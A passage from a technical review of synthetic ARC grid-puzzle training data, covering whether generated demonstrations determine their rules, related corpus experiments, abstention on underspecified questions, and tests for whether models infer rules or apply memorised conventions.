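The researchers reviewed every task during generation and improved the generator as they went. A research assistant then checked whether each task applied its rule consistently and whether the three demonstrations determined that rule. About 6.2% of the tasks, or roughly 100, failed one of these checks, although they had already passed the automatic conditions and the researchers' review. After corrections, a second audit found four faulty tasks among the 1,600. In 69% of tasks, at least one tested model solved each of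 the ten queries, which also suggests that the tasks are solvable.

Human reviewers can notice competing rules that no programming language lists, including those that people find natural, but they can miss rules that come more easily to a model. The border puzzle, for instance, would probably pass a human review despite its competing rule that subtracts colour codes. Reviewing 1,600 tasks by hand is feasible, but reviewing 95,993 is not. Human judgement is therefore better suited to a test set, which can be small, while a large training set needs tests that a computer can run.

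### Generators with no reported check

Nguyen and Trinh compared their corpus with earlier generators and found no report that Li and colleagues or NVARC tested whether a task's examples determine its rule. The teams may have run checks they did not describe, but the filters Li and colleagues list have other purposes. The filters require a program to produce at least four pairs, give the same output for the same input, and keep grids within 30 by 30 cells. They also remove programs that do arithmetic on colour codes and problems in which every output equals its input.

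Such filters can let through tasks whose demonstrations omit part of the rule, as happens with one program that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. Its grids have three stripes, each in one of eight colours chosen at random, and the rule replaces every colour with a fixed partner, such as green with yellow. Three grids can show all eight replacements, but three random grids do so only about 1% of the time. With three random demonstrations, 63% of random queries contain a colour that is missing from the demonstrations' input grids. A solver who guesses that partners always swap, so that yellow also becomes green, can fill many of these gaps. Even then, 17% of the queries contain a colour whose partner is missing from those input grids too.

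The program also pairs the same colours every time. Unless the developer recolours whole tasks, a network can lower its loss by storing the eight replacements in its weights, which is its only option for the missing colours. Cole and Osman describe this mechanism, and it occurs here in a program of about a dozen lines that passes every listed filter.

A task's examples can be labeled correctly and still not determine its rule. For a newer set of generators covering 609 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent write a generator and a separate verifying program for each task, and human reviewers had to correct 19 of the 609. Of 22 suspected problems found in the review, nine were errors in the official example pairs, some only one cell out of place, and seven were faults in the synthetic data. Agreement between the two programs shows that both implement the same rule,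 but a solver who sees only a few pairs may be unable to find it.

NVARC won the 2025 contest without reporting that its training tasks are unambiguous. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, while Cole and Osman's team came third with 12.64%. The two systems differed in far more than their training tasks, so the ranking does not show whether over-specification helps or hurts.

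### Teaching the name of the rule

Developers can add evidence to the training target as well as to the demonstrations. For some generated riddles, Cole and Osman's network had to predict the names and settings of the functions behind the rule in addition to the output grid. If r stands for the names and settings and both targets have equal weight, the loss for one task is

−log p(y | D, x; θ) − log p(r | D, x; θ).

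The second term can correct a network when the grid cannot. On a query without a touched rectangle, only the second term penalizes a network for following the touching rule instead of the crossing rule, because the two rules have different names. Cole and Osman report that training on both targets gave more robust performance than training on either alone, but they publish no figures for the comparison.

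Training a network to name the rule can strengthen the bias if the demonstrations don't settle the rule, so good demonstrations are still necessary. In the earlier example with five random demonstrations, the question of touching is unresolved in 59% of tasks but affects the query's answer in only 6%. A network that predicts only grids has to guess the generator's convention in that 6%. If it must also name the rule, it has to guess in all 59%, so it is trained on the convention about ten times as often.

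The names also have to be unique. If two programs compute the same function, the loss penalises a network for naming one when the generator used the other. Nguyen and Trinh's test for duplicates would remove this problem, which affected more than a third of their candidates.

The most detailed way to name a rule is to write it as a complete program. Li and colleagues trained one network to write the rule as Python code and another to draw the output grid, using the same problems for both. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the first solved 18.8% and the second 15.3%, but they solved largely different puzzles. Using the drawn grid only when no program fit the demonstrations raised the score to 26.5%. Stating a rule and applying it seem to be partly separate skills, which may be why Cole and Osman found it useful to train both. Li and colleagues did not, however, train a single network on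 both targets.

Other generators describe the rule in ordinary language. Lehmann and colleagues attach two explanations to each task, one of what the input grids contain and one of the steps that lead to the output. The generator's author writes both as templates, and the generator fills in details such as an object's colour or a stack's direction. Reviewers have to check these texts along with the grids, because an explanation that fits most of a generator's tasks can be wrong for an unusual one.

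Nguyen and Trinh compute their explanations directly from the programs, but only 4,400 of the 12,000 rules have their own explanation, and the rest have placeholder text. When they trained a reasoning model on data with such explanations where its reasoning normally goes, it solved far fewer puzzles than before. They suspect that explanations written with the answer already known teach a model to state a rule without first looking for it.

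## What over-specified data improves and what it costs

Researchers have tested checked corpora mainly by training a model on them and counting how many real ARC tasks it then solves. These tests have not shown that over-specification itself helps, and they were unlikely to, because none of them also trained a model on the same tasks with the decisive demonstrations removed.

### Training on 12,000 checked rules

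Nguyen and Trinh used their corpus to continue training NVARC's grid model, a 4-billion-parameter network that outputs the answer grid directly. Each version of the model attempted 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with test-time training on every task. The released model averaged 28.96% over four runs. After further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, it averaged 31.72% over 22 runs.

The table compares these scores with those of the models that also trained on synthetic tasks. FORGE50 is an older catalogue of 591 rule-specific programs. The shape-balanced generator uses 72 short programs and evenly covers every query size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30.

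| Further training | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 4 | 28.96% |
| 1,920 real tasks | 22 | 31.72% |
| 1,920 real tasks, then a mix with 25% FORGE50 tasks | 1 | 29.31% |
| 86% FORGE50 tasks, 12% real, 2% handmade | 1 | 28.47% |
| 1,920 real tasks and all 95,993 corpus tasks | 1 | 28.61% |
| 1,920 real, 3,600 shape-balanced and 1,980 corpus tasks | 1 | 28.06% |
| 36,000 shape-balanced and 1,090 real tasks | 2 | 26.88% |

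Scores from repeated runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so two configurations run once each must differ by about 5.4 points before the difference means much. The model trained on the whole corpus scores 3.1 points below the real-task average, which could be chance. But the six runs with synthetic data average 28.0%. If they vary as much as the repeated runs did, the gap between their average and the real-task average is about four times the gap's standard error. Their scores can't be distinguished from the released model's, so the synthetic tasks seem to have cancelled the benefit of the real ones without doing much further damage.

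Combining models did not help either. Nguyen and Trinh ran a corpus-trained model on some of the four graphics cards and the real-task model on the others, and five such runs averaged 30.53%. The best configuration used the real-task model on all four cards with better scheduling and averaged 33.06%.

The models could learn synthetic tasks without getting better at real ones. During shape-balanced training, the number of new tasks solved from the same generator rose from 14 to 148 out of 240, while correct answers on real evaluation tasks went from 9 to 8 out of 47.

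### Why the corpus results leave the question open

Nguyen and Trinh's comparison of real and synthetic tasks doesn't show whether synthetic tasks should make their rules unambiguous. NVARC's developers had already trained the starting model on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more synthetic tasks after extensive training on them. People wrote both the real tasks and the hidden ones, so some of the gain from real tasks may come from conventions that human authors share. In that case, a learned prior would be helping the model.

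The models also differed in how much they practised on real tasks. The real-task model took about 18 training steps per record, each on a rotated or recoloured copy. The model trained on the whole corpus made one pass over two copies of each task. If the corpus included the real tasks, they made up about 2% of that model's examples.

The corpus also differs from ARC. Its median input has 750 cells, compared with 361 in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. The output has the same shape as the input in 10% of corpus pairs and 70% of evaluation pairs. Corpus outputs never contain a colour missing from the input, but 12% of evaluation outputs do. Some of these differences come from the rule language and others from the selection of pairs, which required at least two output shapes per task for most of the corpus.

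In one side experiment, a model absorbed a convention of this corpus, where every input has a colour key along its border. Real tasks have no such key. Nguyen and Trinh trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write programs using the corpus's library, then had it write 120 programs for 15 real tasks. After training on 512 examples, 85 of the programs failed while trying to read the key, and after 3,000 examples, all 120 did. The library's functions are written for grids with a key, so any program that calls them is likely to fail on a grid without one, but the model kept writing such programs for grids that plainly had none.

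### Fine-tuning on ARC-TGI

Lehmann and colleagues obtained more encouraging results with general language models that had no special training on ARC. They drew 100 tasks from each of 200 generators and used half for training and half for testing. Accuracy on the test half rose from 8% to 16% for Phi-4 and from 6% to 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 9% to 6% for Qwen3-8B, which got worse on 56 generators and better on 47.

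They also tested the models on the public evaluation tasks from the first version of ARC. The ratios they report imply scores of about 8% for Phi-4 and 5% for Llama. Copies of both models tuned on the real ARC training tasks scored about 3%. Qwen scored the same with both kinds of training.

This is the reverse of what Nguyen and Trinh found, but under very different conditions. The generated set had 10,000 tasks and the real training set only 400, so quantity alone might explain the advantage. Lehmann and colleagues compare the two kinds of tuning but don't give the untuned models' scores on the real evaluation tasks, so it is unclear how much either kind helped.

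The choice of 50 training tasks per generator also casts doubt on the improvement. Lehmann and colleagues tried six amounts between 20 and 150. Fifty gave the largest improvement, and the others stayed close to the baseline. Because the benefit nearly disappears at both 40 and 70, it looks partly like luck, and they leave a study with several random seeds to later work. They also didn't test the generators without the conditions on whole tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clear demonstrations from that of extra practice.

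### Rejected tasks, longer inputs and odd examples

The drawbacks of over-specification are easier to establish than its benefits. Strict tests like Nguyen and Trinh's reject many rules, especially those with long programs. A generator can run longer to produce more rules that pass, but it can't replace a kind of rule that always fails, as cropping did. Losing whole kinds of rules is serious if networks need varied tasks to learn in-context inference at all.

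Extra demonstrations also make tasks longer. If all grids are the same size, a task with five demonstrations and a query is 50% longer than one with three and a query, so the same amount of training text holds a third fewer tasks. The median corpus task takes 5,749 tokens in NVARC's format, compared with 3,068 for a public evaluation task, partly because the corpus task's grids are larger.

Long tasks may not fit into the model's context. NVARC's test-time training drops demonstrations that exceed the context limit. The limit was 8,192 tokens in the released system, and the longest task in the corpus has 11,076 tokens. If only the dropped demonstration showed what happens when objects touch, the model receives an underspecified task even though its author over-specified it.

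Plentiful evidence also makes training unlike the test, where demonstrations are few and sometimes deliberately ambiguous. A similar mismatch hurt Shin and colleagues' Karel network on problems with a single example. The corpus was also still hard despite its clear demonstrations. Nguyen and Trinh's tuned versions of a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model solved at most 5 of 30 held-out corpus tasks, although they answered 30% to 33% of real evaluation queries with a single attempt at each.

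### No practice in handling doubt

If every training query has one determined answer, a model achieves the lowest loss by always being certain of that answer. It gets no practice at recognizing when a question leaves the answer open. Studies of reasoning models on questions with missing information suggest possible effects of this.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one premise from well-posed problems so that they no longer had exactly one valid answer. This is close to removing the only discriminating demonstration from a grid task. They counted a model as *abstaining* if it pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information. On 582 school maths problems with a number removed, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained 44% of the time, and its responses averaged 219 tokens. s1.1-32B, a reasoning model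 built from it, abstained 16% of the time and averaged 5,024 tokens. The models often noticed the gap early but went on rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant.

Not every reasoning model did badly. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 56% of these problems, slightly more than any of the ordinary models.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science. Longer reasoning made a reasoning model more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

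To find where the habit comes from, Kirichenko and colleagues tested saved copies of the open Tülu models from successive stages of training. On questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, when the models learn to imitate example answers. They think the examples may have contained too few such questions, but they did not add more to see whether abstention recovered.

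Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran that kind of test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using reinforcement learning on maths problems. They trained four models on about 40,000 answerable problems, then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by versions that another model had made unanswerable. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The table shows each result after ordinary training and after training with the unanswerable problems.

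| Model | Refusals on unanswerable maths | Accuracy on school maths | Accuracy on competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, and this generalized to unanswerable factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. All four models lost accuracy on the competition set, though the losses are uncertain because the set has only 40 problems.

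Of these studies, only the controlled experiment by Shi and colleagues bears directly on the design of training tasks. Fan and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides the share of open questions in their training. Shi and colleagues used maths word problems, so applying their findings to grid puzzles is an extrapolation. Their experiment also does not support leaving gaps in tasks and marking the generator's answer as correct, because the models learned to recognise open problems by being rewarded for saying that they were open. A grid task that does not establish whether touching counts, but accepts only the answer based on crossing, rewards a guess.

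### Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples

An older experiment seems to contradict the advice to over-specify. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) used sentences with two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor location. A hidden rule labelled each sentence X or Y based on one of the features, and the model had to infer which feature from labelled examples.

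Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 272 prompts from four such tasks and tested it on two tasks with new features. In one version of the training data, both features varied from sentence to sentence. In the control version, only one did, so the sentences might mention both animals and people but always an indoor location. The first version greatly improved accuracy on the new tasks, matching or exceeding OpenAI's best instruction-following model of the time. The control version brought no improvement. They conclude that the ambiguity was crucial to the improvement.

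But most of their ambiguous prompts, which had between 4 and 20 examples each, made the rule clear by the end. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating them, so about one prompt in eight is still ambiguous after four examples and almost none are after twenty. The training data showed a plausible competing rule and then refuted it, as over-specified data should. In the control prompts, one feature stayed the same and so couldn't explain the changing labels, which meant the competing rule was never plausible. A model could tell which feature mattered from the sentences alone.

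On this reading, the experiment suggests that a generator shouldn't remove ambiguity by holding every other feature constant, because that gives the model nothing to choose between. For example, a grid task should include rectangles that a line touches and show what happens to them, instead of keeping lines and rectangles apart. The evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from one model, six simple tasks and only two candidate rules at a time.

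### Accepting several answers or admitting doubt

Some alternatives keep the open tasks and change how training scores them. If a generator can list the rules that fit the demonstrations, it can accept the output of any of them. With Y standing for the set of those outputs, the loss becomes

−log Σ{p(y | D, x; θ) : y ∈ Y}.

This loss no longer rewards the generator's own choice, but it can strengthen the network's existing bias towards one accepted answer. Suppose the network scores each answer separately and gives the crossing answer a probability of 60% and the touching answer 30%. Gradient descent then raises the crossing answer's score twice as fast, and the gap widens. Training towards an even split between the accepted answers would avoid this.

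Another option is to train the model to report that a task is open. The reward that Shi and colleagues used shows how this changes the incentive. Let u be the model's estimate of the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and c its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)c, so refusing pays when

u > c / (1 + c).

If every training problem has an answer, u is zero and refusing never earns more reward than guessing, even when the guess is poor. If some problems have no answer, a model with a 90% chance of solving a problem should refuse once u exceeds 47%. With only a 25% chance, it should refuse once u exceeds 20%, so this reward also encourages giving up on hard problems that do have an answer.

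Later methods require more than a refusal. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also reward a 3-billion-parameter model for naming the missing information, which a stock refusal can't do. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore has the model first judge whether a question is answerable and stop if it isn't. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, train models with a reward for efficiently checking whether a task contains the information needed to solve it. This improved abstention in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters by 14.7% on average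 and shortened their reasoning by 44%.

Grid generators could supply such training data with little extra work. A generator that tests competing rules already finds tasks in which a competing rule fits the demonstrations but gives a different answer to the query. It could label these tasks "undetermined" instead of discarding them, or ask the model to name the case the demonstrations leave out. The accuracy of the labels would depend on the list of competing rules. Shi and colleagues found that about 13% of a reviewed sample of unanswerable maths problems were faulty, even though a strong model wrote them. ARC contests also give no credit for abstaining, so a contestant would prefer a model that uses its two attempts on the two most plausible answers.

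### Correcting a bias at test time

A developer can also leave the training data alone and rely on test-time training to remove a bad habit. Cole and Osman argue that a solver that starts with a wrong assumption interprets the grids according to it, and that training on the demonstrations lets it reinterpret them. Test-time training tripled their main model's score, but they also credit it with fixing errors of one or two cells in answers that follow the right rule. The scores do not show how much each effect contributed to the gain.

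Nguyen and Trinh's results suggest that training on a task's demonstrations before answering has limits as a remedy. Every model in their table trained on 128 altered copies of each hidden task's demonstrations, yet the models with synthetic data still scored below the real-task model. If training on synthetic tasks had left unhelpful habits, a few minutes of this extra training did not remove them. More of it is not necessarily better, since a run with two passes over 160 copies and a slightly different search for answers scored 20.00%.

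The method is also slow, taking 193 to 870 seconds of training per task on one graphics card, and it cannot resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations.

### A matched experiment

To isolate the effect of over-specification, a researcher would need two sets of tasks that differ only in whether the demonstrations settle the rule. They could build both sets from the puzzle with lines and rectangles. In the settled version of each task, two of the five demonstrations contain a rectangle that the line touches. In the open version, the line in those two demonstrations is one cell further from the rectangle, so the crossing and touching rules give the same output. The rule, the query, the other demonstrations, the grid sizes and the number of tokens stay the same.

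The researcher should also vary how often the generator uses the crossing rule, for example in 100%, 80% and 50% of tasks. If the rule never varies, a model can memorise it from either set, and the experiment could wrongly suggest that clear demonstrations are useless. The 80% mix is probably the most informative, because only the settled set can penalise a model for applying the common rule when the demonstrations show the rare one.

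These choices give six training sets. A seventh, with one touched rectangle in the demonstrations instead of two, would show whether a second example helps when one is enough to determine the rule. An eighth could keep the open tasks but make "undetermined" the correct answer whenever the query depends on touching, which would test whether training models to recognize ambiguity works better than removing it from the tasks.

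The researcher would mainly measure how often each model follows demonstrations that clearly show the touching rule. They should measure this before and after test-time training, because that training might hide a difference between models. Each set also needs several random seeds, since the seed alone can determine which rule a network learns. Nguyen and Trinh trained their real-task model in 10 hours on one modest graphics card. At that rate, eight sets with five seeds each would take about 400 hours.

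Scores on real ARC tasks would be a much weaker measure. Even if the only noise were the 1.94 points that Nguyen and Trinh observed between runs, detecting a two-point difference with 80% probability would take about 15 runs per set, and detecting a one-point difference would take about 59. Few real tasks depend on what happens when a line touches a rectangle, so a model could absorb that convention completely and still score almost as well on the benchmark.

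## Testing whether a model learned the intended transformation

Developers usually check a model on new tasks from the generator that produced its training data. This detects ordinary overfitting, but the new tasks share the generator's conventions. If the generator always applies the crossing rule, a model that stored this rule and a model that infers it from the demonstrations each time can both score 100%.

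Testing on a generator that mixes the two rules barely helps show whether a model infers the rule from the demonstrations. Suppose the generator applies the touching rule in 20% of tasks, and 10% of queries contain a touched rectangle. A model that always applies the crossing rule then fails only 2% of tasks, even if every task's demonstrations show which rule applies.

New tasks may also use rules that appeared in training. Nguyen and Trinh held out 600 rules from their corpus, but 457 of them reappear in one of the training sets they derived from it. None of the input-output pairs do, so a check for repeated grids would miss the overlap.

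Accuracy on tasks from outside the training generators is hard to interpret too. The Llama model that Lehmann and colleagues tuned did much better on new tasks from its training generators than on ARC's public evaluation tasks. But the evaluation tasks have different rules and may be harder, so the gap doesn't show that the model absorbed a convention. More specific tests need to change only one thing at a time.

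### Three models and one query

In the puzzle where blue lines turn red rectangles blue, suppose a query has two red rectangles, one that a line crosses and one that a line only touches. Three models have trained on examples from a generator that always applied the crossing rule. The first infers the whole rule from the demonstrations. The second infers most of it but always leaves touched rectangles red, regardless of the demonstrations. The third relies completely on memorisation and ignores the demonstrations. The table shows the answers expected from each.

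| What the model receives with the query | Reads the demonstrations | Has a fixed convention | Ignores the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from the training generator | Crossed blue, touched red | Crossed blue, touched red | Crossed blue, touched red |
| No demonstrations | A guess | A guess | Crossed blue, touched red |
| Demonstrations in which crossed rectangles turn green and touched ones stay red | Crossed green, touched red | Crossed green, touched red | Crossed blue, touched red |
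| Demonstrations in which touched rectangles also turn blue | Both blue | Crossed blue, touched red | Crossed blue, touched red |
| Demonstrations without a touched rectangle | Either answer | Crossed blue, touched red | Crossed blue, touched red |
| Touching demonstrations and a request for the rule | "Crossed or touched" | "Crossed" | "Crossed" |
| Touching demonstrations, an output with both rectangles blue, and a request for an input with only red rectangles | Both red | No such input | No such input |

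These models are idealised. A real model may use the demonstrations in some attempts and rely on a learned habit in others, and it may make drawing errors that match none of the columns.

### Removing or replacing the demonstrations

Removing the demonstrations tests for complete memorisation. If the model still gives the right answer, the query and the weights were enough to produce it. On a public ARC puzzle, this probably means the puzzle was in the model's training data.

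If accuracy collapses when the demonstrations are removed, the model was using them, but perhaps only for the format. A network that has never received a task without demonstrations may produce nonsense because the input is unfamiliar. Replacing the demonstrations with ones that follow another rule avoids this problem. If crossed rectangles turn green in the new demonstrations, a model that still draws them blue is ignoring the demonstrated color.

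Passing this test rules out very little. The model with a fixed convention passes because it takes the colour from the demonstrations. A model that uses the demonstrations only to identify a familiar task, and then retrieves the stored rule, also passes. To detect this second kind of model, the replacement should combine features in a way that never occurred in training.

### One query with two sets of demonstrations

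Researchers can detect a fixed convention by keeping the query the same and changing the demonstrations so that the right answer changes. For example, a touched rectangle stays red in one version's demonstrations and turns blue in the other's. The pair should count as solved only if the model gets both versions right. A model with a fixed convention gets half the individual tasks right, which looks like partial ability, but it solves no pairs.

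The crossing version also controls for errors in drawing the grid. Suppose the model follows the demonstrations with probability a and otherwise applies the crossing rule, and that it carries out either rule correctly with probability s. Its accuracy is then s on the crossing versions and a × s on the touching versions, so dividing the second by the first gives a. For instance, accuracies of 90% and 54% mean the model follows the demonstrations 60% of the time.

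This estimate is too low if the model has practised the touching rule less and draws that rule's outputs less reliably. If the wrong answers exactly match the crossing answer, the model is applying its convention. If they have misplaced cells, it may know the right rule but execute it badly.

With access to the model's probabilities, a researcher can also measure how strong the convention is. For demonstrations D and query x, let

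L(D) = log₂ [p(both blue | D, x; θ) / p(only crossed blue | D, x; θ)].

When the demonstrations don't determine whether a touched rectangle turns blue, L measures the learned prior, which is −2 bits for an ideal predictor trained on the 80/20 mix. Adding a demonstration in which a touched rectangle turns blue should make L strongly positive. If L barely changes, the model is not using the new evidence.

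The original puzzle does not specify how to treat touching, and the network in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* gave both answers. This does not show whether the network would follow a demonstration that did specify it. A researcher could test this by adding such a demonstration in two versions, one supporting each answer. The network learns each puzzle by test-time training, so the researcher would have to repeat that training for each version. This takes a little over a minute on one data-centre graphics card.

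A model that solves the pairs may still be choosing between two stored rules, which is enough to handle the convention correctly but not to infer unfamiliar rules. A third version, in which touched rectangles turn green, would test whether the model can learn a rule that the generator never used.

### Queries chosen to expose a competing rule

When the demonstrations determine the rule, queries on which the intended rule and a particular competing rule give different outputs can test whether the model follows the competing one. If 10% of random queries contain a touched rectangle, a model that mishandles only these cases still scores 90%, but it scores zero when every query contains one. Its wrong grids should also match those the competing rule would produce, since otherwise the model may have failed for another reason.

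Passing a test rules out only the alternative rules that the researcher thought of. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a puzzle in which coloured shapes overlap like a stack of paper and the solver must find the one at the bottom. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. Because the shapes above hide part of the bottom one, this rule fits every demonstration and gives the right answer on all the puzzle's test grids. A test grid with a thin, sparse shape on top would expose the difference, but researchers are unlikely to add one without first seeing the model's rule.

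Some tests disrupt a whole family of competing rules, such as those that rely on the digits used to represent colours in a language model's input. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". On the public evaluation tasks from the first version of ARC, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its scores fell from 22.5% and 23.5% to 16.8% and 13.5%.

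They conclude that the model has overfitted to the usual encoding. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the model was doing arithmetic on colours. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process than rows of digits. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would distinguish these explanations, because it breaks most numerical coincidences but keeps the familiar format. Isomorphic perturbation testing renames the trains for the same reason.

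### Many instances of one rule

A model can answer a single query correctly by luck or by applying a different rule that gives the same answer. *ConceptARC at Scale* therefore gives each of its 1,600 tasks ten queries. The best of the eight language models it tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of all queries correctly. It got at least one query right in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

If each query had the same, independent chance of success, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right in about 1% of tasks. The actual figure is much higher because the model applies some rules reliably and others only occasionally.

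The model answers each query in a separate attempt, so it has to infer the rule each time. Six correct answers out of ten could mean that it found the right rule six times, or that it found the rule every time but drew four grids incorrectly. The pattern of failures can help distinguish these cases. If the model fails on exactly the queries with a touched rectangle, it is following a competing rule. If it fails mostly on large or crowded grids, drawing errors are a more likely cause.

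Ten random queries can miss a rare difference between the learned rule and the intended one. A model whose rule errs on 10% of grids gets all ten right 35% of the time, whereas a single query on which the two rules disagree would expose it.

*ConceptARC at Scale* also trained VARC, the small vision network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, on the new tasks. VARC learns each task from its example pairs during training, then answers new queries without seeing the pairs again. With three pairs per task, it answered 17.6% of queries correctly and got all ten queries right in 2% of tasks. With 24 pairs per task, it answered 77.4% of queries correctly and got all ten right in 58.3% of tasks, ahead of every language model. The language models, however, still saw only three pairs per task.

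One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that three pairs let the network learn partial rules or shortcuts. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a competing rule that differs from the intended one on 10% of grids would agree with all three random pairs 73% of the time, but with all 24 only 8% of the time. But more pairs also give the network more practice in drawing the outputs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training on 24 pairs that all fit both the intended rule and a chosen competing rule would separate them.

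Sampling new tasks, with new demonstrations as well as new queries, gives similar results. Lehmann and colleagues drew 50 tasks from each of 200 generators. Qwen3-30B solved at least one task from 148 of the generators, but more than half the tasks from only 35 of them.

### Asking for the rule in words

In October 2025, Beger, Yi and colleagues published a study of the rules that models state for grid puzzles. They used ConceptARC, a set of 160 deliberately easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to return an output grid and the rule in words. The models received the puzzles as digits in one condition and as images in another.

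The researchers sorted the rules by hand, along with rules from an earlier study of human solvers. An *intended* rule captures the concept the puzzle's author had in mind. An *unintended* rule works on the demonstrations but misses that concept, and an *incorrect* rule fails on the demonstrations. The table shows the results at medium reasoning effort with access to Python. The three middle columns are shares of the correct grids, and the last two are shares of the wrong grids.

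| Solver and input | Tasks with a correct grid | Correct grid, intended rule | Correct grid, unintended rule | Correct grid, incorrect rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 29.6% | 20.8% |
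| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 27.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 20.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | not collected | not collected |

When the grids were written as digits, o3 solved slightly more tasks than people did, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 27% of the grids it got right. People did so for 7% of theirs, or 9% excluding the many human rules that were too unclear to classify.

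The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and had no digits to exploit. When given images, o3 still often gave unintended rules, but it could analyse the images with Python and may have turned them back into numbers. Gemini and Claude gave few unintended rules with images, but they produced only 28 and 33 correct grids, respectively.

The wrong grids are more direct evidence about ambiguity. When the grids were written as digits, o3 gave a rule that fitted every demonstration for 61.5% of its wrong grids, and most of these rules were unintended. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule works on all the demonstrations but fails on the query, so it is a competing rule in the strict sense.

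When o3 worked without Python, raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 68% to 77%. Unintended rules also accounted for more of its wrong grids, rising from 24% to 48%. This supports the idea that better solvers check their rules against the demonstrations and are left with the errors that checking can't catch.

LeGris and colleagues found competing rules far less often, in at most 6.7% of the errors they reconstructed. But their method finds only rules that are a small edit away from a correct program, so it would probably miss a rule that sorts objects by colour number. A wrong grid also doesn't usually identify a single rule. For the human errors they could reconstruct, a median of two different programs produced the same grid. The two studies also used different models and puzzles, so the true share of errors that come from competing rules may vary widely.

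### Right rules, wrong grids and unfaithful statements

A wrong grid doesn't prove that the model has the wrong rule. When shown the tasks as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of them but drew the correct grid in only 29%. The gap was wider for Gemini, at 24% and 6%. Errors of perception, such as a misjudged grid size, appeared in 49% to 77% of the models' answers to images. Scoring only the grids would have counted many of these errors as failures of reasoning.

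The opposite error is to trust a stated rule that the model did not use. Beger, Yi and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and it did in 92% to 98% of cases across the models and formats. This agreement doesn't show that the rule produced the grid, because a model could also draw a grid without using the rule and then write the rule to match. Agreement also can't distinguish between rules that give the same grid, as "crossed" and "crossed or touched" do on a query without a touched rectangle.

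In a stronger check, a person or another program applies the model's stated rule to new discriminating queries, and the researcher compares the results with the model's own grids for the same queries. If the model's stated rule is "crossed or touched" but it leaves touched rectangles red, the stated rule doesn't describe what the model does.

Sorting rules by hand also takes judgement. When four researchers independently sorted 192 rules, any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average. The models were less consistent than the researchers. On 48 tasks that each model attempted three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, so a single stated rule is one of several that the model might give.

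Newer models are much more capable than the three in this study. GPT-6.2 scores very high on the first two versions of ARC, so few of its grids are wrong, but those scores don't measure how many of the correct grids rest on unintended rules. Accuracy was a poor guide to this in 2025, when o3 solved the most tasks with digits but Claude, which solved the fewest, had the largest share of intended rules.

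### Asking for a program and for other uses of the rule

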